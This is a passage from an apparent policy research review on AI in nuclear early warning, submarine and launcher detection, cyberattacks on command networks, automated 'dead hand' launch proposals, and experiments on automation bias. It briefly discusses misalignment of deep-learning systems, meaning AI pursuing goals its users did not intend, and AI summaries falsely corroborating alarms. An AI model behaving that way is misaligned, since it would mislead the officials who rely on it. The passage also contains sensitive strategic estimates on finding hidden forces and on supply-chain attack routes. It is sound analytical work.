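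Now suppose that the sensors share some errors, so that when the first gives a false alarm, the second does too one time in ten. The joint false-alarm rate becomes 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack falls to about 9 per cent. The officers would see the same two alarms in both cases. Each sensor would have the same record when tested alone, so separate tests could not reveal the shared errors.

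The United States compares infrared with radar data to try to keep sensor errors independent. Saltini and colleagues describe a strict version of this practice, in which the system raises an alert only after two independent kinds of sensor have detected a threat. That is hard to reconcile with Knight-Boyle's account, in which a first report can reach the president before radar could detect the missile. If his account is right, the president might have evidence from only one kind of sensor during the first minutes.

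AI could weaken this separation if one model processed both kinds of data, or if two models were trained on the same faulty simulation of an attack. Software might also use the satellite's track to set the radar's search criteria, making the radar more likely to "confirm" that track.

So far the best measurements of shared errors come from LLMs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models that had answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Buying models from two leading developers may therefore provide a less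 independent second opinion than it seems to.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging the answers of three equally accurate forecasters cuts the variance of the error by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only about 15 per cent if the correlation is 0.77.

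Neither study tested sensors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) comes a little closer, since it includes classifiers for images and tables of numbers. Two neural networks trained on the same table made strongly correlated errors, but correlations were less widespread among the image classifiers than among the LLMs. Satellites that detect heat and radars that detect radio echoes also produce different data, whereas the LLMs answered identical exam questions. Separate classifiers for satellite and radar data would therefore probably share fewer errors than two LLMs that read the same intelligence reports. Shared errors are a greater danger later, when software merges the sensor data or several advisers consult similar models.

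Shanahan describes how one model's mistake can become another's input, so that a small error early in the chain can have a large effect at the end. Suppose an LLM reads the satellite alarm and writes that intelligence "also indicates" an attack. An officer who counted this as a second source would put the chance of an attack at 91 per cent, when it was still 1 per cent because the summary had added no evidence. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help with this error, because an officer who knows where a summary came from can avoid counting the same evidence twice.

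### Uses that technical experts rate as safer

Mishra and Reiner's primer is mainly a catalogue of technologies, including maintenance software that predicts breakdowns, rule-based "expert systems", image analysis, language processing and Pathfinder, a programme that combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD. It lists reliable resistance to deception and trustworthy reasoning as unsolved problems, along with a shortage of military training data. Some of its descriptions are loose. For example, it describes expert systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but also as programs that improve with experience. A system that keeps learning may later give a different output for the same input, so engineers would have to test it again.

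In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, Saltini (2025) names four weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI: unreliability, opacity, exposure to cyberattack, and misalignment (pursuing goals that its users did not intend). In early warning, these could lead a system to report a missile that does not exist or miss a real one. She argues that the risk depends on the model, its task, and how much human control and backup it has. She considers the use of AI acceptable only if its failure would never have catastrophic consequences.

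This is a sensible test, but a backup passes it only if the fault that makes the AI fail leaves the backup working. An image classifier backed up by a human analyst might pass if the analyst sees the original image, but fail if the analyst sees only the classifier's label.

Saltini considers AI most useful in narrow tasks with backup and oversight. She also finds training and wargaming promising, because a model's tendency to invent things could present officers with situations they had not expected. Chernavskikh, by contrast, worries that AI in wargames may only repeat what is already known. A model could do either, so the people running an exercise would still have to decide which surprises were realistic. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. These judgements fit Austin Long's ranking well, and in all the favoured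 uses people have time to find a mistake before anyone acts on it.

Experts disagree about how far AI has already spread. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI was under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the American nuclear laboratories. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3. The laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning system, so their contracts are weak evidence that integration is under way. But Shanahan's statement is too strong, given General Cotton's testimony about adopting AI in nuclear systems.

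Researchers at Russia's defence ministry share Western think tanks' caution about the technology. Chernavskikh reports that they see the opacity of current models and the difficulty of controlling them as a major obstacle to using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces. Some experts expect nuclear-armed states to keep using rule-based software for the same reasons.

### Could software catch what people miss?

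Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, set out a serious argument that AI could make warning safer by reducing both false alarms and missed attacks, because it can process large amounts of data quickly. Agahi gives more specific examples. Software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or notice an odd pattern in a sensor's readings that points to a fault, both of which a tired officer might fail to do.

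How much AI helps depends on the kind of mistake. Software that looks for faults would probably have flagged the failed chip in 1980 at once, but it would have flagged the realistic simulation in 1979 only if it had also checked the sensors. In 1995, comparing the Norwegian rocket with earlier launches might have made things worse, because the rocket resembled a Trident missile. Agahi accepts that recognising a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a threat.

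A checking program also has to use evidence that the first system did not use, or at least fail in different ways. Suppose such a program reviewed every alarm from the original sensor and dismissed nine in ten false alarms, but also one in a hundred alarms caused by real attacks. The chance that a remaining alarm was true would rise from 1 to 9 per cent, while the share of missed attacks would double to about 2 per cent. A country whose submarines can retaliate later might accept this trade-off, but one that feared losing its whole force might not.

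Officers would still need to see any mismatch between satellite and radar data, as in 1979, and not just a combined score. One safeguard would be a checking program that could mark an alarm as doubtful but never raise or strengthen one. Its mistakes would still be dangerous because they would reduce warning time or hide an attack, but they could not create a false reason to launch.

### No public test of a real system

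Outside researchers study civilian models, published sensor physics and research datasets, then reason about what a military version would do. None of this analysis draws on tests of a nuclear warning system in service. Saltini and colleagues say they "connected the dots" from public sources because so much is classified. Real systems may have safeguards or faults that outsiders do not know about. Shanahan adds that no existing model or simulation captures the whole American nuclear command system in a real crisis, so the government's own engineers face a similar problem.

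The joint false-alarm rate, the most important number in the two-sensor example, is especially hard to measure. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that two sensors raise a false alarm together less than once in a million occasions would therefore take about three million occasions without a joint failure, or more than 8,000 years at one occasion a day. Engineers can run three million simulated trials much faster, but the simulation will include only the shared faults that someone thought to model.

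## Technical estimates of threats to hidden forces and command networks

Submarines at sea and missile launchers on the road give a state its most reliable second-strike capability, because an attacker does not know where they are. To eliminate that capability, an attacker would have to find nearly all of them, tell them apart from other vessels and vehicles, and keep track of them until its weapons arrived. AI could help with each step, but only if sensors supply usable data.

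### Listening for a submarine

Navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller without alerting it, but usually gives only the direction of the sound and not the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. It works better against quiet submarines, but they can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so they have time to move off. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick (2025) gives this example in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a detailed analysis of whether missile submarines can stay hidden.

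Searchers can use a method called Bayesian search to combine faint clues about a submarine's location. Finabel (2026), a cooperation body of European armies, describes software that generates many paths a submarine might have taken, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as new signals arrive. AI could improve this process by picking a submarine's sound out of background noise and by merging reports from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. According to Asia Times, David Stupples thinks such software could also learn to predict where submarines will go, and might make the oceans transparent.

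Some limits on tracking submarines come from the data rather than the software. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sensor has picked up a submarine or only noise, so even a low error rate produces many false contacts. Listening for longer helps, but the sea's random distortion of sound limits the gain. False contacts can also line up by chance into a convincing path. According to Stefanick, when false contacts are dense enough, tracking software can lose a real target even with unlimited computing power.

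Satellite radar can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine causes at the sea surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that this works reliably against a submarine moving slowly at great depth. Satellites that could search through cloud and at night would have to send out their own signals. The other side would notice those signals and could jam or deceive the sensors.

Even a perfect sensor needs time. Suppose that a searcher could sweep a whole area once in a time T, and that the submarine moves at random and may slip into waters already searched. The chance of finding it by time t is then

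P(found) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

which reaches 95 per cent only after about 3T and 99 per cent after about 4.6T. Stefanick calculates that ten attack submarines looking for five missile submarines would have a 77 per cent chance of finding all five within 180 days, but only about a 10 per cent chance within 60 days. That is for the fairly small waters near home where Russia and China keep their missile submarines. American patrol areas are roughly ten times larger, so a search there would take about ten times as long.

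If AI doubled the range at which the searchers could hear a submarine, they would sweep the area in half the time, and the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise from 10 to about 48 per cent. Better sensors could therefore matter even if they fell well short of making the oceans transparent. However, the searchers would have to keep following each submarine they found while they looked for the rest. The search would also need ten attack submarines, about two-fifths of the American ones in the Pacific by Stefanick's count for 2022, and a war over Taiwan would create many other uses for them.

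The alternative is to follow each missile submarine from the moment it leaves port. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines during the Cold War, and a former commander of its Pacific Fleet later said it had known exactly where they were. Soviet missile submarines were vulnerable even without AI because they were much noisier than American ones. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or establish it over China.

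### The dispute over transparent oceans

*Transparent Oceans?*, from the Australian National University, is the main published case that submarines will no longer be able to hide. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn that the task of countering future detection "may be insuperable". The nine researchers, whose fields include marine science, engineering and nuclear physics, reasoned from first principles about what science might one day detect. This approach can identify methods that no navy has built yet, but it is less useful for judging whether anyone could run such a system across an ocean while the submarines' owner tried to disrupt it.

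Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk in 2026 that the United States cannot count on hiding something as large as a missile submarine for the next five to ten years, let alone fifty. He exaggerated the size by speaking of millions of tons. A cylinder with the dimensions that Stefanick gives for a missile submarine would displace about 23,000 tonnes. More importantly, size makes a submarine easier to find only if it produces a signal that a sensor can detect, and McGuire did not name a sensor that could do this. Pranay Vaddi said in the same conversation that transparent oceans were not close.

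Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He finds one real gain, from using AI to process passive sonar, and calls it evolutionary. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and adds that published neural networks for sonar still perform worse when the signal is weak relative to the noise, as it is with a quiet submarine.

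The sceptics have the stronger case for American submarines over the next two decades, because they examine specific sensors and consider every stage from detection to attack. Their conclusion is less certain for Russia and China, whose submarines depend partly on mines, aircraft and seabed sensors to keep American attack submarines away. Stefanick himself wants the United States to keep testing new ideas, in case an unexpected combination of sensors works.

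### Finding a launcher on the road

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when tension rises. The difficulty of targeting them then depends mostly on how long ago they were last seen. A launcher that can drive freely at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it was last seen after five minutes, and within 30 kilometres after half an hour. The last column of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that one warhead would destroy any launcher within 3 kilometres.

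| Time unseen | Area that could contain the launcher | Minimum number of warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 79 square kilometres | 3 |
| 15 minutes | about 710 square kilometres | 25 |
| 30 minutes | about 2,800 square kilometres | 100 |

A launcher confined to roads could reach less ground than this. But it could also keep moving unseen while the attacker's missile was in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so even a perfect satellite image taken at launch would be out of date by then, unless the missile could change its aim in flight. Weapons closer to the target would leave the launcher less time to move. Vaddi suggests that a conventional weapon already circling nearby could hit a launcher sooner than any American nuclear weapon, whereas a nuclear attack might need two or three weapons per launcher.

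AI can shorten the gap between sightings by examining satellite images as soon as they arrive, which human analysts could not do for a whole country. The gap still depends on how often satellites image the area. Cloud blocks ordinary cameras, though not radar, and a tunnel hides a launcher from both. The software also has to tell launchers from lorries. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 100,000 lorries, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to check.

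Launcher crews can give away their position through the data they leave behind. According to the Russian government, a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023 after their mobile phones revealed where they were. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, uses this case to show how such data can guide an attack. AI could search the data for the movements of launcher crews, and tunnels and camouflage would not help much.

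*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a self-published essay by pimpale, makes the boldest claim about launchers. Its scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace and gives either the United States or China a clear lead in military research. Satellites and AI image analysis could then find most of the launchers on the road, though the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. The essay accepts that finding most of them is not enough and relies on about 100,000 interceptors in space to stop the remaining missiles. It says the United States has 44 interceptors today, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. The argument therefore depends much more on AI making space hardware far cheaper than on AI reading satellite images.

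### How many launchers might survive

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying every launcher is about 36 per cent (0.95^20) for a country with 20 launchers and about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100) for a country with 100. On average, one launcher would survive in the first country and five in the second. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. This supports the view in SIPRI's 2025 paper that states with small arsenals have more to fear.

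Assuming that each launcher's survival is independent can overstate the chance that some will survive. If every crew uses the same type of radio and the attacker learns to track it, the launchers will survive or be destroyed together. The chance that none survives could then approach 95 per cent, however many there are. Weapons that hide in different ways give better protection against such a discovery, which is one reason for a country to keep both submarines and mobile missiles.

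### AI on the side of the hider

The country hiding its forces can also use AI, and it has some advantages near its own coast. Fixed sensors there can record background noise continuously, and its navy knows where its own vessels were during the recordings. Stefanick therefore expects neural networks to help a country detect intruding submarines in its home waters more than they help the intruders. If the defender's sensors detect intruders at three times the rate that intruders detect missile submarines, the defender will make the first detection 75 per cent of the time. A missile submarine that might be followed can also deliberately lead its pursuer past those sensors.

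AI can also generate false signals, such as the sound of a submarine that is not there. Stefanick expects this to improve decoys but not revolutionize them, because a loudspeaker playing a recording already works as one. Edward Geist of RAND, cited by Shaw and colleagues, goes further and forecasts that planting false data in an opponent's systems will become easier than detecting it. If he is right, an attacker could never be confident that it had found every launcher, but a defender would also have more reason to doubt its own warning systems.

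Using AI to manage hidden forces could expose them. In their SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that an enemy might extract sensitive data from a military AI model and use the data to locate important facilities or people. A model that planned patrol routes for mobile launchers would be an obvious target.

### Cyberattacks on command networks

An attacker that cannot find the weapons might try to cut them off from warnings and orders. In 2026, tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by AI developers showed that leading models had become much better at cyberattacks, including long ones carried out with little human help. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level.

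These results do not transfer directly to nuclear networks. Models can learn about common commercial software from public code and documentation, but governments keep nuclear command software secret. An isolated network has no internet connection through which an AI agent could try thousands of approaches, so an attacker would need an insider, a maintenance computer or a tampered part. Very old equipment may use hardware and programming languages that few people still know, and an attacker would struggle to get a copy of the equipment to practise on. A successful attack on a test network is good evidence of skill but does not show that the attacker could reach a nuclear network.

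Neither isolation nor age makes a network safe. Old software can contain faults that no one has looked for, and an isolated network still needs spare parts, which attackers can tamper with. Shaw and colleagues mention the pagers and radios that exploded in the hands of Hezbollah members across a wide area in 2024. The victims had not connected anything to an enemy's network, but they had bought equipment from a commercial supply chain that the attackers had got into.

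Digital modernisation will change the command network that an attacker faces. New equipment can add encryption and monitoring, but it usually also brings more software, more suppliers, regular updates and more links between systems, any of which could give attackers a way in. If the new parts resemble commercial ones, the skills that AI models show in tests will become more relevant. Any estimate of the risk to today's American network could be out of date within a decade. Shaw and colleagues, by contrast, criticise the modernisation plan for largely reproducing an architecture from the early years of the software industry.

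Chernavskikh and Palayer describe an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim could interpret this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent, even if the attacker never entered a nuclear network.

Vaddi thinks scholars have paid a little too much attention to cyber weaknesses in nuclear command, given how slowly AI is entering it. This is a fair reply to worries about fake information in AI decision support, but a weaker one to worries about attackers using AI, because attackers' AI can improve even if nuclear command adopts none.

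### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

For the NTI report, published in November 2025, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The report raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because AI and other technologies can corrupt the information the human relies on. Several interviewees worried about a president making "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy could use false reports to provoke a launch, discredit a real warning, or make the president doubt the readiness or loyalty of the forces. A rule requiring a human decision would not help in these cases, because a human would still be making the decision.

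The report also argues that software could use stolen or purchased data to identify missile crews and support staff, then send each a tailored deception on a personal phone, where their commanders would not see it. One interviewee described "digital decimation", a campaign prepared over years that would weaken a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more when the attacker activated it.

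The 10 per cent figure comes from one person's scenario, not a measurement. Shaw and colleagues also write that computer models can predict people's behaviour better than their spouses can after observing as few as 500 social media actions, but the 2015 study they cite is about judging personality. They present the interviews as a range of views, not a consensus. McGuire is less alarmed about false information because AI can also help detect it, and he sees little in the problem that is specific to nuclear weapons.

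The central argument still holds without these details. If an enemy had corrupted the satellite and radar data during the false alarm of November 1979, the American officers would still have been in the loop, but they would have had nothing to check the warning against. Shaw and colleagues suggest that several different AI models could vote on a warning. This would help less if the models made the same errors, as the language models that Kim and colleagues tested often did.

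### Acting on a capability that may not exist

Technical estimates are best at showing what an attacker would need, such as ten attack submarines for six months or a sighting of every launcher every few minutes. They can rule out some claims, but they do not give the probability that a secret programme has met those conditions, because states hide how noisy their submarines are and how far their sensors reach.

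Leaders often have to make decisions about submarines before it is clear whether the vessels can stay hidden. McGuire describes buying submarines as a commitment of 30 to 50 years, longer than the 20 years that Stefanick's main forecast covers. McGuire would still build the new American Columbia class, but he wants the government to plan for the possibility that it will not be invulnerable. Vaddi thinks that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

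AI also makes such fears hard to check. A government can count a rival's missile silos from space, but it cannot inspect the rival's algorithms. For this reason, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect states to disagree about the balance of power. A state cannot easily prove that it lacks a way to track submarines. If it can break into an enemy's command network, it will keep this secret so that the enemy doesn't fix the vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect hidden forces even against a superintelligent AI. But, like Geist and Lohn, they warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to fire.

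The consequences of being wrong also push leaders towards acting early. A leader who wrongly trusts that the submarines are safe could lose the country's ability to retaliate, while one who wrongly doubts it might only buy more missiles or keep the existing ones on higher alert. Unnecessary doubt can therefore look like the less harmful mistake to a single government, although missiles on higher alert make an accidental war more likely for both sides.

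## Experiments with people on automated threats and machine advice

In a crisis, a leader might also try to frighten an opponent into backing down by announcing that a computer will now decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. No government is known to have made such a threat, so researchers have tested it in surveys of volunteers and politicians. Other experiments test how readily people follow a machine's advice and how experienced officials react to a rival's AI.

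### Throwing out the steering wheel

A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would also ruin the country that made it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, looked for ways around this problem in the 1960s. He imagined two mountain climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe it, since both would die. But if the first climber moves to the edge, where he might slip, the danger is real even if he would never choose to jump.

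The same logic applies to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel go in time and hasn't already thrown out his own.

Leaders can limit their own choices by making public threats that would be humiliating to abandon, or by letting junior officers launch nuclear weapons. In both cases a person still has to fire, and an opponent may expect that person to hesitate. A computer would not hesitate unless it had been programmed to weigh the consequences. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) therefore argue that an automated threat should be more credible, meaning that the target thinks a launch is more likely if it defies the threat, and that the target should then be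 more willing to back down.

A simple inequality shows what the argument requires. Let p be the chance of a nuclear strike if the target crosses the line and q the chance if it backs down. L is the loss from a strike and C is the cost of giving in. A target that considered nothing else would back down when

(p − q) × L > C

The argument is that automation raises p, the chance that the target is attacked if it resists. But a machine that might fire by mistake also raises q, the chance that the target is attacked even if it backs down, which makes backing down less useful. If p rose from 10 to 20 per cent and q from 1 to 11 per cent, the gap between them would stay at nine percentage points, and the target would have no more reason to back down than before.

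### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that new Russian and Chinese weapons were rapidly reducing the time American leaders would have to respond to an attack. They suggested that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes their description of a system with "predetermined response decisions". People would choose the responses in advance, and the software would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the forces.

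The aim is to convince an enemy that killing the president or cutting communications would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same reason, though it kept officers in the launch process. Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin repeated the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. These changes make an attack more worrying, but they are not evidence that software would reliably recognise one.

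False alarms are the most obvious objection. A computer built to act faster than a president would leave officers little time for the checks that showed the attack of November 1979 was simulated. If a single alarm were enough to trigger a launch, each false alarm from the illustrative sensor, about one every three years, would start a war. Designers could make the computer wait until it detected nuclear explosions on American soil and lost contact with the leadership. That would prevent most mistakes, but the United States would lose many of its silo-based missiles before the computer acted.

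The choice of data can also bias a computer's results. In a 2025 draft of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials selected data for it that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983.

Another objection to automated threats is that people would lose the chance to stop a mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a leader could not recall a missile launched by mistake. A leader could keep an off switch, but an opponent might then expect him to use it, and the automated threat would lose much of its advantage over an ordinary one.

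An opponent may also doubt that the system exists or that anyone has turned it on. Perimeter became widely known only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it could hardly have convinced Americans who had not heard of it that Soviet leaders were bound to carry out their threats. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work even if the target only suspects that it is automated. They suggest that a government could demonstrate the system or announce it. But a demonstration would show only that the system worked, and the government could still leave it off in a crisis.

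O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, rejected the American proposal within a month. Some conservatives who favour a strong nuclear force also oppose it. Peters, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, says the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, though he wants the Pentagon to use language models to study escalation. An older safeguard against the loss of the president is to let military commanders launch in certain circumstances, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did. This has its own dangers, but it leaves the decision with a person who can doubt the warning.

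### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument with an invented crisis set in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine has ended, and Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin, Russia's leader, threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

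In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents in both groups read that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and those given the automated version also read that the system is on. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when an opponent doubts that the automated threat is real.

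Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also used a seven-point scale to rate their support for British participation in the strikes. The table shows the effect of automation in each of the three studies.

| Sample and date | What each person saw | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | One version | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed the strikes, against 10.9% |
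| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | One version, with softer wording | Higher | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of parliament (MPs), October 2024 | Both versions, in random order and with softer wording | No significant difference: about 39% for both | Higher: about 9 points fewer supported the strikes |

The softer wording left out the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The public may have been reacting partly to that stark sentence at first.

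The result for MPs matters most because they are closer to power, but it is the least certain. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz give a p-value of about 0.02, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 percentage points. In the 2025 draft, the average shift on the seven-point scale was only 0.18 points. The draft also tested a vaguer threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that threat, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's own control moved MPs 0.39 points towards backing down, about twice the effect of automating the threat.

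The MPs' answers also fit the theory poorly. Automation made them more willing to back down, but they did not think it made a launch significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since no one can bargain with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

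The answers about accidents add to the puzzle. In the first public survey, automation raised the estimated chance of a strike by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and the estimated chance of a mistaken strike by slightly more than 13 points if it did not. The difference between the two chances, p − q, therefore did not grow on average. Among MPs, p − q averaged 12.2 points when Putin had control and 10.9 when the computer did, according to the draft. By the simple inequality, automation gave neither group more reason to give in. Respondents may have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO backed down, or they may have reacted to a general sense of dread. The surveys are better evidence that an automated threat can frighten people than that it works by Schelling's logic.

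Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to hurt Russia politically. But in the first survey, automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat from Russia, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. This may be because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

### Following a machine's advice

Even without automation, a mistaken launch could also happen if the person in charge trusts a machine too much. This automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's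 combat system had, by the paper's account, correctly identified the plane as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only people in cities. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft.

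In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser had either completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn also randomly varied whether the advice was right. Overall, participants switched their answer 23 per cent of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it. They measured this knowledge with an index that combined people's familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and their answers to two quiz questions. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the chance of people switching their answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for those with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. They argue that people who know a little about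 AI trust it too much because they do not yet know its limits.

The right-hand end of this curve is less certain than the rest. The model's published coefficients imply that the 16 per cent figure is for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19 per cent. The formula also puts the peak at about 0.42. More than three-quarters of participants scored below that, so for most people in the model, greater knowledge of AI went with greater reliance on it. The uncorrected averages, however, show reliance falling earlier, from around the middle of the sample.

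Switching to follow an adviser with extensive training could also be sensible, since participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. A better sign of good judgement is whether people switched when the advice was right and ignored it when it was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy by this measure rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

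People followed the human adviser more often than the AI when the adviser had extensive training, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in training. Harder rounds increased switching by about 3.5 percentage points with AI advice and about 4 points with human advice. Time pressure and poor images therefore seem to make people rely more on advice, whether from a human or an AI, which is a problem for nuclear warning even without AI.

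In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey, and concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training was the reason. The survey respondents had taken the test by mid-2023, and many people got used to chatbots in the two years before the cadets took it. The cadets also all came from one American institution, where the course director invited cadets to volunteer and 45 per cent did. Kahn and colleagues call their findings limited.

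### Officials facing a rival's AI

Crisis exercises come closer to the work of government. *Algorithmic Stability* reports two that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a nuclear-armed country, Green, in a dispute between its ally Orange and a nuclear rival, Purple. CSIS randomly divided them into a group that received intelligence on how far Purple had adopted AI and a group that knew only that Purple had some.

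Purple escalated over three rounds, whatever the players did. It began with a political crisis, then struck Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third round it hit Green's early-warning radars, satellites and airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. Players chose their responses from a menu and rated the risk that each would lead to nuclear escalation.

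The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated nuclear risk. However, in the third round the players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose a stronger conventional response. They argued that escalating would prevent greater hostilities, and they wanted to make up for their lack of intelligence about Purple. The better-informed players preferred limited strikes, partly because they thought they were signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders. Some of the less-informed players worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on outdated information.

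The groups also did not differ significantly in how they responded to the opening political crisis. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the exercise is too small to support that conclusion. With about 15 people in each group, a statistical test would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for human behaviour. The players also discussed their choices in groups, so their answers were not fully independent. The stronger conventional response calls for caution too, because CSIS made about six main comparisons. If AI had no effect at all, six independent tests would still have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

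The exercise also gave Purple AI in every version and varied what the players knew about it. The players did not use AI themselves. The exercise is therefore useful evidence on uncertainty about a rival, but it cannot show whether AI advice would make officials more aggressive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a larger exercise on AI in nuclear command, with more than 60 officials and experts, but that exercise was meant to guide a workshop discussion.

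Other research suggests that the technology in a game can matter a great deal. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied how officers, officials and academics from several countries managed a crisis involving cyber weaknesses in nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many players who could attack their opponent's command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The players knew that no one would die, so these percentages do not predict what governments would do.

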